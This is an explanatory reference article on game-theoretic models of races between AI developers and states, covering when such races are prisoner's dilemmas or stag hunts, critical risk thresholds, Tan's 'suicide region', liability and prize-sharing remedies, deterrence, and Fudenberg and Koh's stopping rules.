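# Deterrence and restraint in AI development races with a critical level of risk

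## How an AI race is set up as a game, and what makes a risk critical

In an AI race, several developers, which may be companies or states, each try to build advanced AI before the others do. The first to succeed may get much of the gain in markets, influence over standards and military power. But many researchers fear that a developer could lose control of a system more capable than people, and that this would ruin its rivals as well as itself. Catastrophe here means an event that permanently ends every developer's payoffs, whoever caused it.

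Economists and political scientists study such rivalries with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised its best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, and it became a standard model of arms races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman with the first formal treatment of an AI race, in 2016. Whether an AI race is also a prisoner's dilemma, as commentators often assume, depends on how dangerous racing is, and a very small game is enough to show why.

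### One game with two developers

A game consists of players, the moves each can make, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. The game below is an illustration made for this reference, and it uses round numbers rather than estimates.

Two equally strong developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0. A joint pause is worth *s* = 0.8 to each, since both keep the AI they already have but give up or postpone the prize. Losing to a safe winner is worth *v* = 0.3. A racing winner causes catastrophe with probability *p*.

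A developer that races alone wins and has an expected payoff of 1 − *p*. Its pausing rival gets 0.3 if the winner's system is safe and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.3(1 − *p*). If both race, each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.65(1 − *p*), the average of the other two.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.8 ; 0.8 | 0.3(1 − *p*) ; 1 − *p* |
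| **A races** | 1 − *p* ; 0.3(1 − *p*) | 0.65(1 − *p*) ; 0.65(1 − *p*) |

Each cell lists A's payoff first. A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a given move by the other. A pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

Suppose B pauses. A then gets 1 − *p* from racing and 0.8 from pausing, so it prefers to race only while *p* is below 0.2. This threshold, 1 − *s*, is the critical risk level, above which a developer prefers pausing to racing if its rival also pauses. The critical level is higher when a joint pause is worth less. It would be 5 percent if pausing together were worth 0.95, and 50 percent if it were worth 0.5. It does not depend on *v*, the payoff for losing.

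The critical level of risk depends on how bad a developer considers catastrophe to be. The value of 0 means that catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing. If a developer instead values it at −*C*, the critical level is (1 − *s*)/(1 + *C*). With *s* = 0.8, this is 0.1 if catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, and 0.02 if it is nine times as bad.

If B races, A gets 0.65(1 − *p*) by racing and 0.3(1 − *p*) by pausing. Both payoffs have the factor 1 − *p*, so racing is better at every *p* below 1, and joint racing is always an equilibrium. Assigning a harsher value to catastrophe doesn't change this, because A bears the expected loss *pC* whether it races or pauses.

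### The same race as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt

At a risk of 10 percent, A gets 0.9 by racing and 0.8 by pausing if B pauses. If B races, A gets 0.585 by racing and 0.27 by pausing. Racing is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever B does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because both developers race and get 0.585 each, although they would each get 0.8 if both paused.

At 40 percent risk, racing against a pausing rival brings 0.6, which is now less than the 0.8 from pausing too. Against a racing rival, racing still brings more than pausing (0.39 versus 0.18). Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both equilibria, and both developers prefer joint pausing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma and argue that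 the race to superintelligence is one.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two motives for defecting in games like these. Greed is the extra payoff from racing when the other side holds back, and fear is the extra payoff from racing when the other side races. In the illustration, greed equals 0.2 − *p*, which falls to zero at the critical level of risk, while fear equals 0.35(1 − *p*), which stays positive unless catastrophe is certain.

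So a developer above the critical level still needs some confidence that its rival will pause. At a 30 percent risk, it should pause only if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is more than about 71 percent. That threshold falls to 51 percent at a 40 percent risk and to about 10 percent at an 80 percent risk. A risk just over the critical level therefore makes a joint pause stable but not easy to reach. This stag hunt is still preferable to a prisoner's dilemma because, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), any change of incentives that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

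Some heads of AI companies describe their own preferences in a way that fits a stag hunt, though such statements are easy to make. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, adding that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

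*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) contains the closest published counterpart to the illustration. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one builds artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thought on most tasks of economic or military importance. The first to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

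A country that accelerates against a baseline rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and incurs a cost *c*. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, it is a stag hunt, which is a type of coordination game. For example, with *A* = 1, *B* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.2, the game changes from one type to the other at *c* = 0.21. Joint acceleration is an equilibrium in both games, because once the rival accelerates, a country incurs *c* whatever it does.

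### What keeps joint racing in place

That result depends on the illustration's assumption that a developer that pauses while its rival races makes nobody safer, including itself. If pausing alone did reduce the danger, joint racing could stop being an equilibrium.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a variant of the game in which disaster harms only the player who races. A player who always plays safe against an unsafe opponent expects a payoff of 5.4 whatever the risk, while two players who are always unsafe each expect 68 times the probability of avoiding disaster. If players choose only between these two strategies, joint unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the risk is below about 0.515. Between 0.515 and 0.921, joint safe play is also an equilibrium, and above 0.921 it is the only one. The upper threshold exists because the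 safe player's payoff does not fall as the risk rises, whereas it would if both players shared the catastrophe.

Another is to give the cautious side a chance of winning. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still be the first to reach superintelligence, and the outcome is then safe. If a racing state wins, the probability of catastrophe is 15 percent. Pausing therefore lowers the overall danger even when the rival races, and each state has two levels of concern at which it switches to pausing, one for a pausing rival and one for a racing rival. Under their formulas, when two equal states are in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival once it considers catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. To pause against a racing rival, it must consider catastrophe about 8.9 times as bad.

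A second racer may also add danger. If one racer alone creates a 10 percent risk and two, with no time for tests, create a 60 percent risk, the payoff from racing together in the illustration is 0.26, slightly less than the 0.27 from pausing while the other races. This is the game of chicken, named after drivers who head toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In its stable outcomes, one side races and the other gives way, except for one outcome in which both choose at random. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early and visibly to racing, which Clifton regards as a danger in itself. If the risk is instead 30 percent with one racer and 70 percent with two, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

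Most of the models that follow assume that a catastrophe would harm all the racers and that one racer pausing alone would not prevent it. The question in these models is therefore why the racers would not all race.

### Hazard, and two things called a threshold

A single probability of catastrophe suits a game played once. Models in which developers can change course need a hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if catastrophe has not already happened.

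The same formula converts the illustration's critical probability of 0.2 into an accumulated hazard of 0.223. A race with a hazard of 1 percent a month therefore reaches the critical level after about 22 months, and a race at 3 percent a month reaches it after between seven and eight. If a race never ends and its hazard is constant and above zero, catastrophe is certain.

Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause ends step hazard at once, but state hazard continues and falls only as safety research makes the existing model less dangerous.

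The literature uses "threshold" for two different quantities. The critical risk level depends on a developer's preferences: it is the danger at which the developer would rather hold back if its rival did. The safety threshold is a property of the technology, the level of AI capability up to which development carries no risk of catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the hazard as zero while the frontier, the capability of the most advanced developer, is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard is positive and never falls as the frontier moves further above it. Safety research and better institutions raise the safety threshold over time.

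Passing the safety threshold does not by itself give developers a reason to stop, because the risk can still be below the critical level. For example, if the frontier has moved just far enough to create a 5 percent risk, two developers with the payoffs in the illustration both keep racing, even though they know they have passed the threshold.

### Holding back by preference and holding back under threat

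Mutual restraint means that all developers hold back because each prefers this to racing as long as the others do the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on rivalry between two countries, describes the typical case, in which both benefit if both hold back, but neither would do so alone. Deterrence means holding a rival back by threatening a damaging response. When the risk is above the critical level, restraint can last without threats, but developers need assurance that the others will also hold back. Below that level, each developer would race even if its rival paused, so a joint pause needs deterrence.

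The effect of a threatened sanction depends on its size. Suppose that, in the 10 percent case, a sanction lowers the payoff of any developer that races by *k*. The gain from racing against a pausing rival is 0.1, so a sanction above 0.1 removes the greed and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where a joint pause is an equilibrium. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium until *k* exceeds 0.315, the size of the fear, so forcing a joint pause takes a sanction about three times as large as making one possible.

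Threats come in two kinds, and one is a return to racing. Abraham and colleagues examine a version in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. This arrangement can hold if the breakthrough is unlikely to come in any one round and if the returns before then are higher when both go slowly. It fails when a single round of cheating may decide the race. The threat is easy to believe because racing is already a country's best response to a rival that races.

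The other kind of threat is to harm the racer directly, through sanctions or sabotage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that sabotage is the dominant policy for both sides in a one-shot game between the United States and China. A threat of harm can work even when the risk is below the critical level, and even late in a race. But the rival knows that carrying out the threat may also hurt the side that made it and invite retaliation.

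### Equilibrium when moves follow one another

A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires every player's plan to be a best response after every possible course of events, including those that never happen. This rules out empty threats, which a Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose A moves first in the illustration, at a risk of 40 percent, and B watches. If A pauses, B does better to pause too (0.8 against 0.6), so A can pause and count on 0.8. Both would race only if A believed that B would race regardless, and B would have no reason to do so after seeing A pause. Joint racing, the bad outcome that persists when neither can see the other's choice, is therefore not a subgame-perfect outcome when B can see A's choice first.

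In a Markov perfect equilibrium, strategies must be best responses in this way and may depend only on the current state. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that state consists of the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold, so a firm cannot punish past conduct that has not affected their current values.

In a Bayesian equilibrium, players who are unsure what kind of rival they face each choose their best response given their beliefs, and they revise those beliefs as they observe more. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm is unsure whether the other firm is rational or is of a type that never stops.

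Studies that use these elements reach conflicting conclusions about whether developers will hold back. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers already in a race keep racing however large the shared disaster would be. Others argue that once the danger is large enough compared with the gain, developers will stop or advance no faster than safety research allows. A third view is that rivals hold back only when racing ahead would provoke a damaging response.

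## The case that developers race however large the danger

People who expect the race to continue claim that no developer can escape the danger by holding back alone. They do not usually deny that the race is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this passage to dispute it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, also critical of racing, describes the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma between states competing for supremacy.

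In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) turns this reasoning into equations and draws from them the stronger conclusion that making the catastrophe worse has no effect on when the parties deploy.

### The option to wait

Tan works in finance and starts from real options theory, which values the right to invest later instead of now. The more uncertain the future, the more waiting is worth, because an investor who waits can go ahead if the news is good and keep the money if it is bad. Competition makes waiting less attractive, since a rival may take the market in the meantime, but it doesn't always lead firms to invest right away. Tan cites a 2002 paper by Weeds on patent races in which enough uncertainty leads both firms to hold off, like marathon runners who pace each other before the sprint.

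By that theory, the United States and China should be hesitating over artificial general intelligence (AGI), yet both are speeding up. Tan's explanation is that two of the theory's assumptions fail here: that investors can lose only the money they invest, and that waiting keeps them safe from a rival's mistakes. A state that waits would still be ruined if a rival's faulty AI ruined everyone.

### Where the size of the disaster drops out

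Two states compete in Tan's model. The first to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − π the result is a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

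The chance π that a system is safe rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to the formula π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.2 a year, one year of research gives an 18 percent chance of a safe system, and reaching an 80 percent chance takes about eight years.

A state wants to deploy first when leading has a higher payoff than following. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels when Tan sets them equal. Each state would rather lead than follow above the trigger value *V* = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), which does not include *D*.

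Tan then asks when deployment is worth its risks to the leader, meaning that the leader's payoff is above zero. The break-even value is *V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. The "suicide region" is the range between the two values. A state in that range expects to lose by deploying, but expects to lose even more if its rival deploys first.

Tan shows the region in a diagram but gives no numerical example. To try one with his equations, suppose that *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and the winner takes everything, so *S* = 0.

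| | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger value | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Break-even value | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Leader's payoff if *V* = 2 | −1.4 | −19.4 |
| Follower's payoff if *V* = 2 | −2 | −20 |

Making the disaster ten times as bad does not change the trigger, but it makes the suicide region ten times as wide. In both columns, the leader is 0.6 better off than the follower.

The probability of disaster, unlike its size, affects the trigger, because the prize is worth having only if the system is safe. If π, the chance that the system is safe, is 0.1 instead of 0.8, the trigger rises from 1.25 to 10. That is little protection if the prize is as large as Tan supposes. He cites estimates of AGI's economic impact in the quadrillions, and for a prize that large even a 1 percent chance of safety would justify deployment, since the trigger would be only 100 times the cost. A state in his model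 would deploy a system with a 50 percent chance of disaster if the prize were large enough, though he remarks in a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding.

Tan's case is arguably stronger than his equations show. In them, a follower that loses to a safe winner gets a payoff of zero, the same as if nobody deployed, although Tan describes such a defeat as the end of the loser's sovereignty. If the payoff for defeat were −1, the trigger in the example would drop from 1.25 to 0.25.

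Tan's result also holds no matter how the value of AI develops over time, because his model compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment. For the same reason, the model does not calculate how long a state should wait or what the option to wait is worth. Tan leaves both questions for later work.

### Why nuclear deterrence may not carry over

The obvious objection is that shared ruin did restrain the nuclear powers. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a superpower that attacked could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. Tan models this in the same way as his AI race. A state that does not attack survives, with a payoff of zero, so it compares a first strike with survival instead of with ruin. Setting *S* = 0 in the break-even formula from the AI race gives the state's trigger, (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is now the chance that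 a first strike disarms the enemy. More destructive weapons therefore raise the trigger, and a dependable second strike raises it further by lowering π.

Tan argues that the AI race lacks this protection for two reasons. A state that wins safely would dominate its rival so completely that the rival could not launch a second strike. If the winner's system is unsafe, the catastrophe also ruins the rival that held back.

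Other writers dispute the first reason. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, even the leading state will be limited in what it can impose on nuclear-armed rivals. They think one state could become unrivalled if AI undermines deterrence. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether winning would bring complete domination.

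Tan's equations can represent a loser that keeps its arsenal, and with it some bargaining power, by setting its share *S* above zero. A modest share has little effect. With *D* = 10, a share of 20 percent raises the trigger from 1.25 to about 2.1, and the suicide region disappears only at 40 percent.

### Warning disasters

Many people hope that a limited AI disaster, a "Chernobyl moment", would frighten states into cooperating before a worse one. Tan's examples include a trading program that sets off a financial crash and a power-management system that cuts electricity to hospitals. He predicts that such an event would not slow the race by itself, because it would persuade governments that *D* is larger than they had thought, and *D* has no effect on the trigger.

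Greater danger could even speed up the race. Suppose a state believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. Leading then has the extra benefit of replacing the rival's riskier system with a safer one, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium is *D* times the difference in safety. With *D* = 10, it halves the trigger to 0.625. With *D* = 20, the trigger falls to zero, and the state would deploy a worthless system just to keep its rival from going first. The states most worried about catastrophe would then be the most eager to race, provided they also trusted their own precautions more than their rival's.

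A disaster is also evidence about how likely AI is to fail, which weakens the prediction. If it lowered both states' estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.5, the trigger in the basic model would rise from 1.25 to 2. That would stop only states close to the trigger, so Tan could still be right when the prize is very large, but because of the prize's size rather than the cancellation. He also makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, through liability or by sharing the prize.

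### Liability and a shared prize

Tan does not expect voluntary pauses to work, since they don't change the payoffs. He first proposes a private liability that falls only on the leader and so cannot cancel out. A developer would have to post capital before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The developer has to provide the money in advance because nobody would be left to collect it after a true catastrophe.

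Tan sets the liability by asking when a planner who cared about both states would deploy. The planner counts the loss of *D* twice and would deploy only above a trigger of (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π, or 6.25 in the example with *D* = 10. A private liability of 2*D* raises the leader's trigger to the same value. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

He accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He therefore recommends the rule for severe but survivable accidents and notes that smaller deposits also help. In the example, a deposit of 5 doubles the trigger to 2.5.

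His formula overstates the deposit his proposal needs. The formula assumes that the leader loses the deposit only when the system turns out to be unsafe, while the proposal takes it from anyone who deploys without a certificate. If an uncertified developer is sure to lose the money, the deposit needed is 2(1 − π)*D*, which is 4 instead of 20. Enforcement is a harder problem. A national regulator could demand deposits from companies, but the players in the model are sovereign states, and there is no authority above the United States and China to hold their money.

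The second remedy is a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits of AGI. The trigger reaches the planner's value when the follower's share of the prize is (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*). This is 40 percent when *D* is 10 and about 49 percent when *D* is 100. At an equal split, leading brings no advantage and the race ends. But a winner strong enough to take everything could also break its promise, so the clause is least dependable where Tan thinks the race is most intense.

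### Two models from RAND

Abraham and colleagues include an outcome that Tan leaves out, in which neither country accelerates and nobody suffers the harm of haste. The example values used earlier for their model were 1 for the first country to build AGI, 0.3 for the second, and a 20 percent chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival. With these values, a country's expected payoffs are as follows.

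| | Cost of haste 0.1 | Cost of haste 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| It accelerates alone | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Both accelerate | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Tan's cancellation appears in the last two rows, where a country facing an accelerating rival gains 0.21 by accelerating too, whether the cost is 0.1 or 0.3. In the first two rows, the cost determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma (at 0.1) or a stag hunt (at 0.3).

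Abraham and colleagues think an agreement to go slowly is likely to fail if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, they call for ways to exchange information and verify commitments, so that each government knows how the other judges the danger and what it is doing. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where rivals restrained themselves because of a common danger.

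The paper acknowledges that its result depends heavily on simple assumptions. It assumes that both countries have the same beliefs and payoffs, that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two, and that exactly one country is certain to build AGI. The game would change if the second country had an advantage, since it might copy the first at lower cost.

Root starts more pessimistically but ends with more room for cooperation. In his first game, mutual cooperation would bring the United States and China the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant policy. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions that could support cooperation on nonproliferation appear only in the last game, where risks from misuse, misaligned systems and the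 spread of the technology build up over time.

In Tan's analysis, catastrophe depends on a single deployment that the rival would carry out anyway. If risk accumulates instead, the two sides can avoid further danger in every period by agreeing to hold back, so even a late agreement has value. A country that holds back alone gets no such benefit while its rival keeps adding to the danger.

### If the rival would also halt

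All of Tan's results depend on his assumption that if a state waits, its rival will deploy. He compares the leader's payoff with the follower's, which is what a state gets when its rival deploys, so the comparison leaves out the possibility that no state deploys.

The trigger changes if a state expects that, should it halt, its rival will also halt with probability *q*. If a lasting joint halt is worth zero to each and the prize is winner-takes-all, the trigger becomes (*I* + *q*(1 − π)*D*)/π. This equals Tan's trigger when *q* is zero and the break-even value when *q* is one. The size of the disaster, *D*, cancels out only when *q* is zero, meaning the state is certain that its rival would not halt in response. With *D* = 100, a 10 percent chance that the rival would also halt raises the trigger from 1.25 to 3.75.

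Putting the joint halt back also reveals which game the two states are playing. If both try to deploy, let each have an even chance of being first, with only the first paying the cost. With *D* = 10, the games are these:

| Value of the system | Best move if the rival waits | Best move if the rival deploys | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Wait | Wait | No race |
| 1.25 to 3.75 | Wait | Deploy | Stag hunt |
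| 3.75 to 6.25 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 6.25 | Deploy | Deploy | Racing pays both |

The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt. Tan correctly describes the bad equilibrium, in which both states race, but there is also an equilibrium in which both wait, and both states are better off in it. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite result largely because their model lets a rival see a halt and match it.

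A defender of Tan's view can reasonably reply that joint waiting may not last. Tan expects the value of AI to grow very fast once systems can improve themselves. When it passes 3.75, a state will deploy even if its rival is waiting. At 3.7, deploying first brings −0.04 and coming second brings −2, so a state that expects its rival to deploy at 3.75 will deploy at 3.7. The rival can work this out and deploy earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every step down to 1.25, where deploying first and coming second bring the same payoff.

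This argument requires a value at which some developer is certain to deploy. With *D* = 100, there is no such point until the value reaches 26.25, and if *D* stands for human extinction, there may be none. The size of the disaster therefore determines whether the unravelling can begin, even though it does not affect the trigger. Safety research could also nearly eliminate the suicide region. If π reached 0.99 during the wait, the trigger in the example with *D* = 10 would be 1.01 and the break-even value would be 1.11.

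Tan gives a second reply in discussing verification. He agrees that reliable monitoring could calm the early part of the race, because a leader that knows its rival is years from success can put safety first. Near the end of the race, he expects a "breakout", in which a lagging state sees that its rival is about to succeed and deploys an unsafe system in self-defence. Monitoring would make that moment easier to see coming, so he wants it combined with a shared prize.

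How serious this is depends on how much a state can gain before its rival reacts. The repeated version of the RAND model gives a way to estimate it. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of haste of 0.1, both countries keep to the baseline under the threat of a permanent return to racing, and that the pace doesn't affect returns before AGI arrives. A country that breaks the arrangement gets 0.76 if AGI arrives before its rival reacts and 0.55 if it doesn't, compared with 0.65 for keeping to it. A country therefore gains by cheating only if the chance of AGI arriving before its rival reacts is above about 48 percent.

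If AGI had a 60 percent chance of arriving within a year, the arrangement would collapse under yearly inspections. With monthly inspections and a steady chance of arrival, the chance between inspections would be about 7 percent, and the arrangement would hold. The model assumes that a cheater's head start disappears once its rival discovers the cheating. If a few months of hidden progress gave a lasting lead, inspections would have to be more frequent, and if one side could complete a breakthrough in secret, Tan's argument would still hold.

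## The case that developers stop once the danger outweighs the gain

Tan's conclusion depends on a rival that would deploy no matter what others did. Other writers assume a rival that would rather stop, and they argue that a large enough danger then ends the race without anyone making threats.

Katzke and Futerman make the informal case in *The Manhattan Trap* by accepting two premises of people who want the United States to race. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, would gain a decisive military advantage. The second is that states act rationally to protect their survival. If so, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. A decisive advantage would also require a very sudden leap in capability, which would leave little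 time to work out how to control the system. Even if it were controlled, a superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the means to overthrow their country's democracy.

A state that takes these dangers seriously prefers not to build superintelligence as long as its rival doesn't build it either. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. If joint restraint were worth only 3, that likelihood would have to be more than one in two. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because they consider a race so much worse than joint restraint. They also think other states would notice the enormous data centres such a project needs, though they concede that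 more efficient or more dispersed training would make the project easier to hide.

Their paper also shows how the same state could race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

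Two of the three dangers support the argument less than they seem to. A state that holds back because a rival might respond by attacking data centres is being deterred. The danger to democracy may also matter little to the people who would hold the new power. Restraint without threats therefore depends mostly on the danger of losing control, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is.

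### How likely catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates the probability of catastrophe at which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. It values a joint pause at zero, a safe win at *W*, a defeat at −*W* and catastrophe at −*D*. The critical level is then *W*/(*W* + *D*), the formula from the opening illustration with a joint pause worth nothing. This is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if nine times as bad, and 1 percent if 99 times as bad.

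The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that restraint cannot work unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. Like Tan, Ash reasoned that a state that loses the race to AGI cannot strike back. The essay responds that the critical level does not depend on how bad losing is.

That is correct, but how bad it is to lose still affects how much trust a pause requires. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the essay's payoffs imply that a state should pause if it thinks its rival will pause with a probability above 44 percent. If defeat is equally bad, the threshold rises to 80 percent. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but Ash's fear makes the good equilibrium, in which both states pause, much harder to reach.

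The value of winning is just as open to dispute. One commenter on the essay points out that, for an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. That would raise both *W* and the critical level. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. A 10 percent probability reaches the critical level only if catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, while at 20 percent four times is enough.

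### A rule for when to stop

Games with a single decision can't show how far a race goes before it stops. Fudenberg and Koh answer that question in *Racing to Ruin* with a model of two identical firms. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops permanently. Throughout, a firm earns higher profits the better its own technology and the worse its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, the hazard of catastrophe depends only on the technological frontier and never falls as the frontier advances. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and their profits continue forever, unless a catastrophe has already ended them.

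Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for another month. Continuing would raise all its later profits by some percentage but risk losing them all. The firm should continue as long as the percentage gain exceeds the risk. If a month adds 3 percent to profits, it is worthwhile at a 2 percent risk but not at a 4 percent risk. In symbols, if π is the firm's profit, *x* its own technology and λ the hazard, it continues while ∂log π/∂*x* > λ. The critical risk level is therefore a hazard equal to the proportional gain in profit.

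The rule doesn't depend on the firm's patience, because the gain and the risk both apply to all later profits. It also doesn't depend on the overall scale of profits, because making all profits a thousand times larger would multiply both the possible gain and the possible loss by a thousand. In Tan's model, a large enough prize justifies almost any risk, but here a firm that stops can keep what it has.

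### The ceiling

While both firms are still developing, each firm's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop at the level both have reached. This firm overestimates its profits, because the rival will keep up and take some of them. The ceiling is the level at which even this firm would stop, which is the first level where the proportional gain for two equally advanced firms is no greater than the hazard.

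They prove that neither firm passes the ceiling in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided each sees at once when the other stops. The proof assumes that progress brings at least as large a percentage gain against a stronger rival as against a weaker one. It then works backwards:

1. Suppose B has already stopped, at or below the ceiling, and A reaches the ceiling alone. A's gain from continuing is no larger than it would be against a rival at the ceiling, and there the hazard already cancels it out. A stops.
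2. Now suppose both firms reach the ceiling together. If A stops, B sees this and is in the position that A was in before, so B stops at once. A keeps its profits against a rival at the same level and faces no further danger.
3. If A continues instead, the best it can hope for is that B stops anyway. By the definition of the ceiling, continuing is worse for A even then. If B continues too, A has lower profits and the danger lasts longer.

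So A should stop at the ceiling, knowing that B will then stop too out of self-interest, as in the opening illustration when B could watch A move first. In the amended version of Tan's formula, this means that *q*, the chance that the rival also halts, equals one.

### The floor

The same rule also sets a minimum for how far the frontier advances. A monopolist, or a firm whose rival never got beyond the starting point, would continue until its proportional gain no longer exceeded the hazard. The frontier gets at least that far in every equilibrium, because the last firm still developing has a rival at or beyond the starting point and so gains at least as much from continuing as the monopolist would.

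Development could end before the floor only if both firms stopped at the same moment. But each firm would then do better to wait an instant, see the other stop, and continue alone with a lead, so a joint stop that early cannot be an equilibrium.

### How much further rivalry takes the race

In one of the paper's examples, a score contest, the firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm's prize grows at rate β as its technology improves, and γ determines how strongly the shares respond to a technological lead. The proportional gain from further progress is β plus γ times the rival's share, since a firm can gain more when its rival has more to lose. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially at rate κ.

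Suppose β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, with time in years. These values are illustrative, not estimates. Firms that are level each have half the prize, so the gain is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 a year. The hazard grows from 0.2 to match this gain in ln(4)/0.4 years, so the ceiling is about 3.47. If a firm's rival stays at the starting point, the firm's gain shrinks as the rival's share does, and the floor is about 1.91.

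If γ is zero, the firms split the prize evenly whatever they do. The gain is then 0.3 in both calculations, and the floor and the ceiling are both about 1.01. The table also covers two fiercer contests and gives the probability that catastrophe has happened by each point.

| Sensitivity of shares (γ) | Floor | Catastrophe by the floor | Ceiling | Catastrophe by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
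| 0 | 1.01 | 22% | 1.01 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 44% | 3.47 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 36% | 4.68 | 94% |
| 10 | 1.02 | 22% | 8.19 | over 99.9% |

In equilibrium, a firm stops when the next step is no longer worth the risk. By then it has taken the risk of every earlier step, so the point where it stops is not a safe one. With γ = 1, firms that try to reach the ceiling have less than a one in four chance of getting there.

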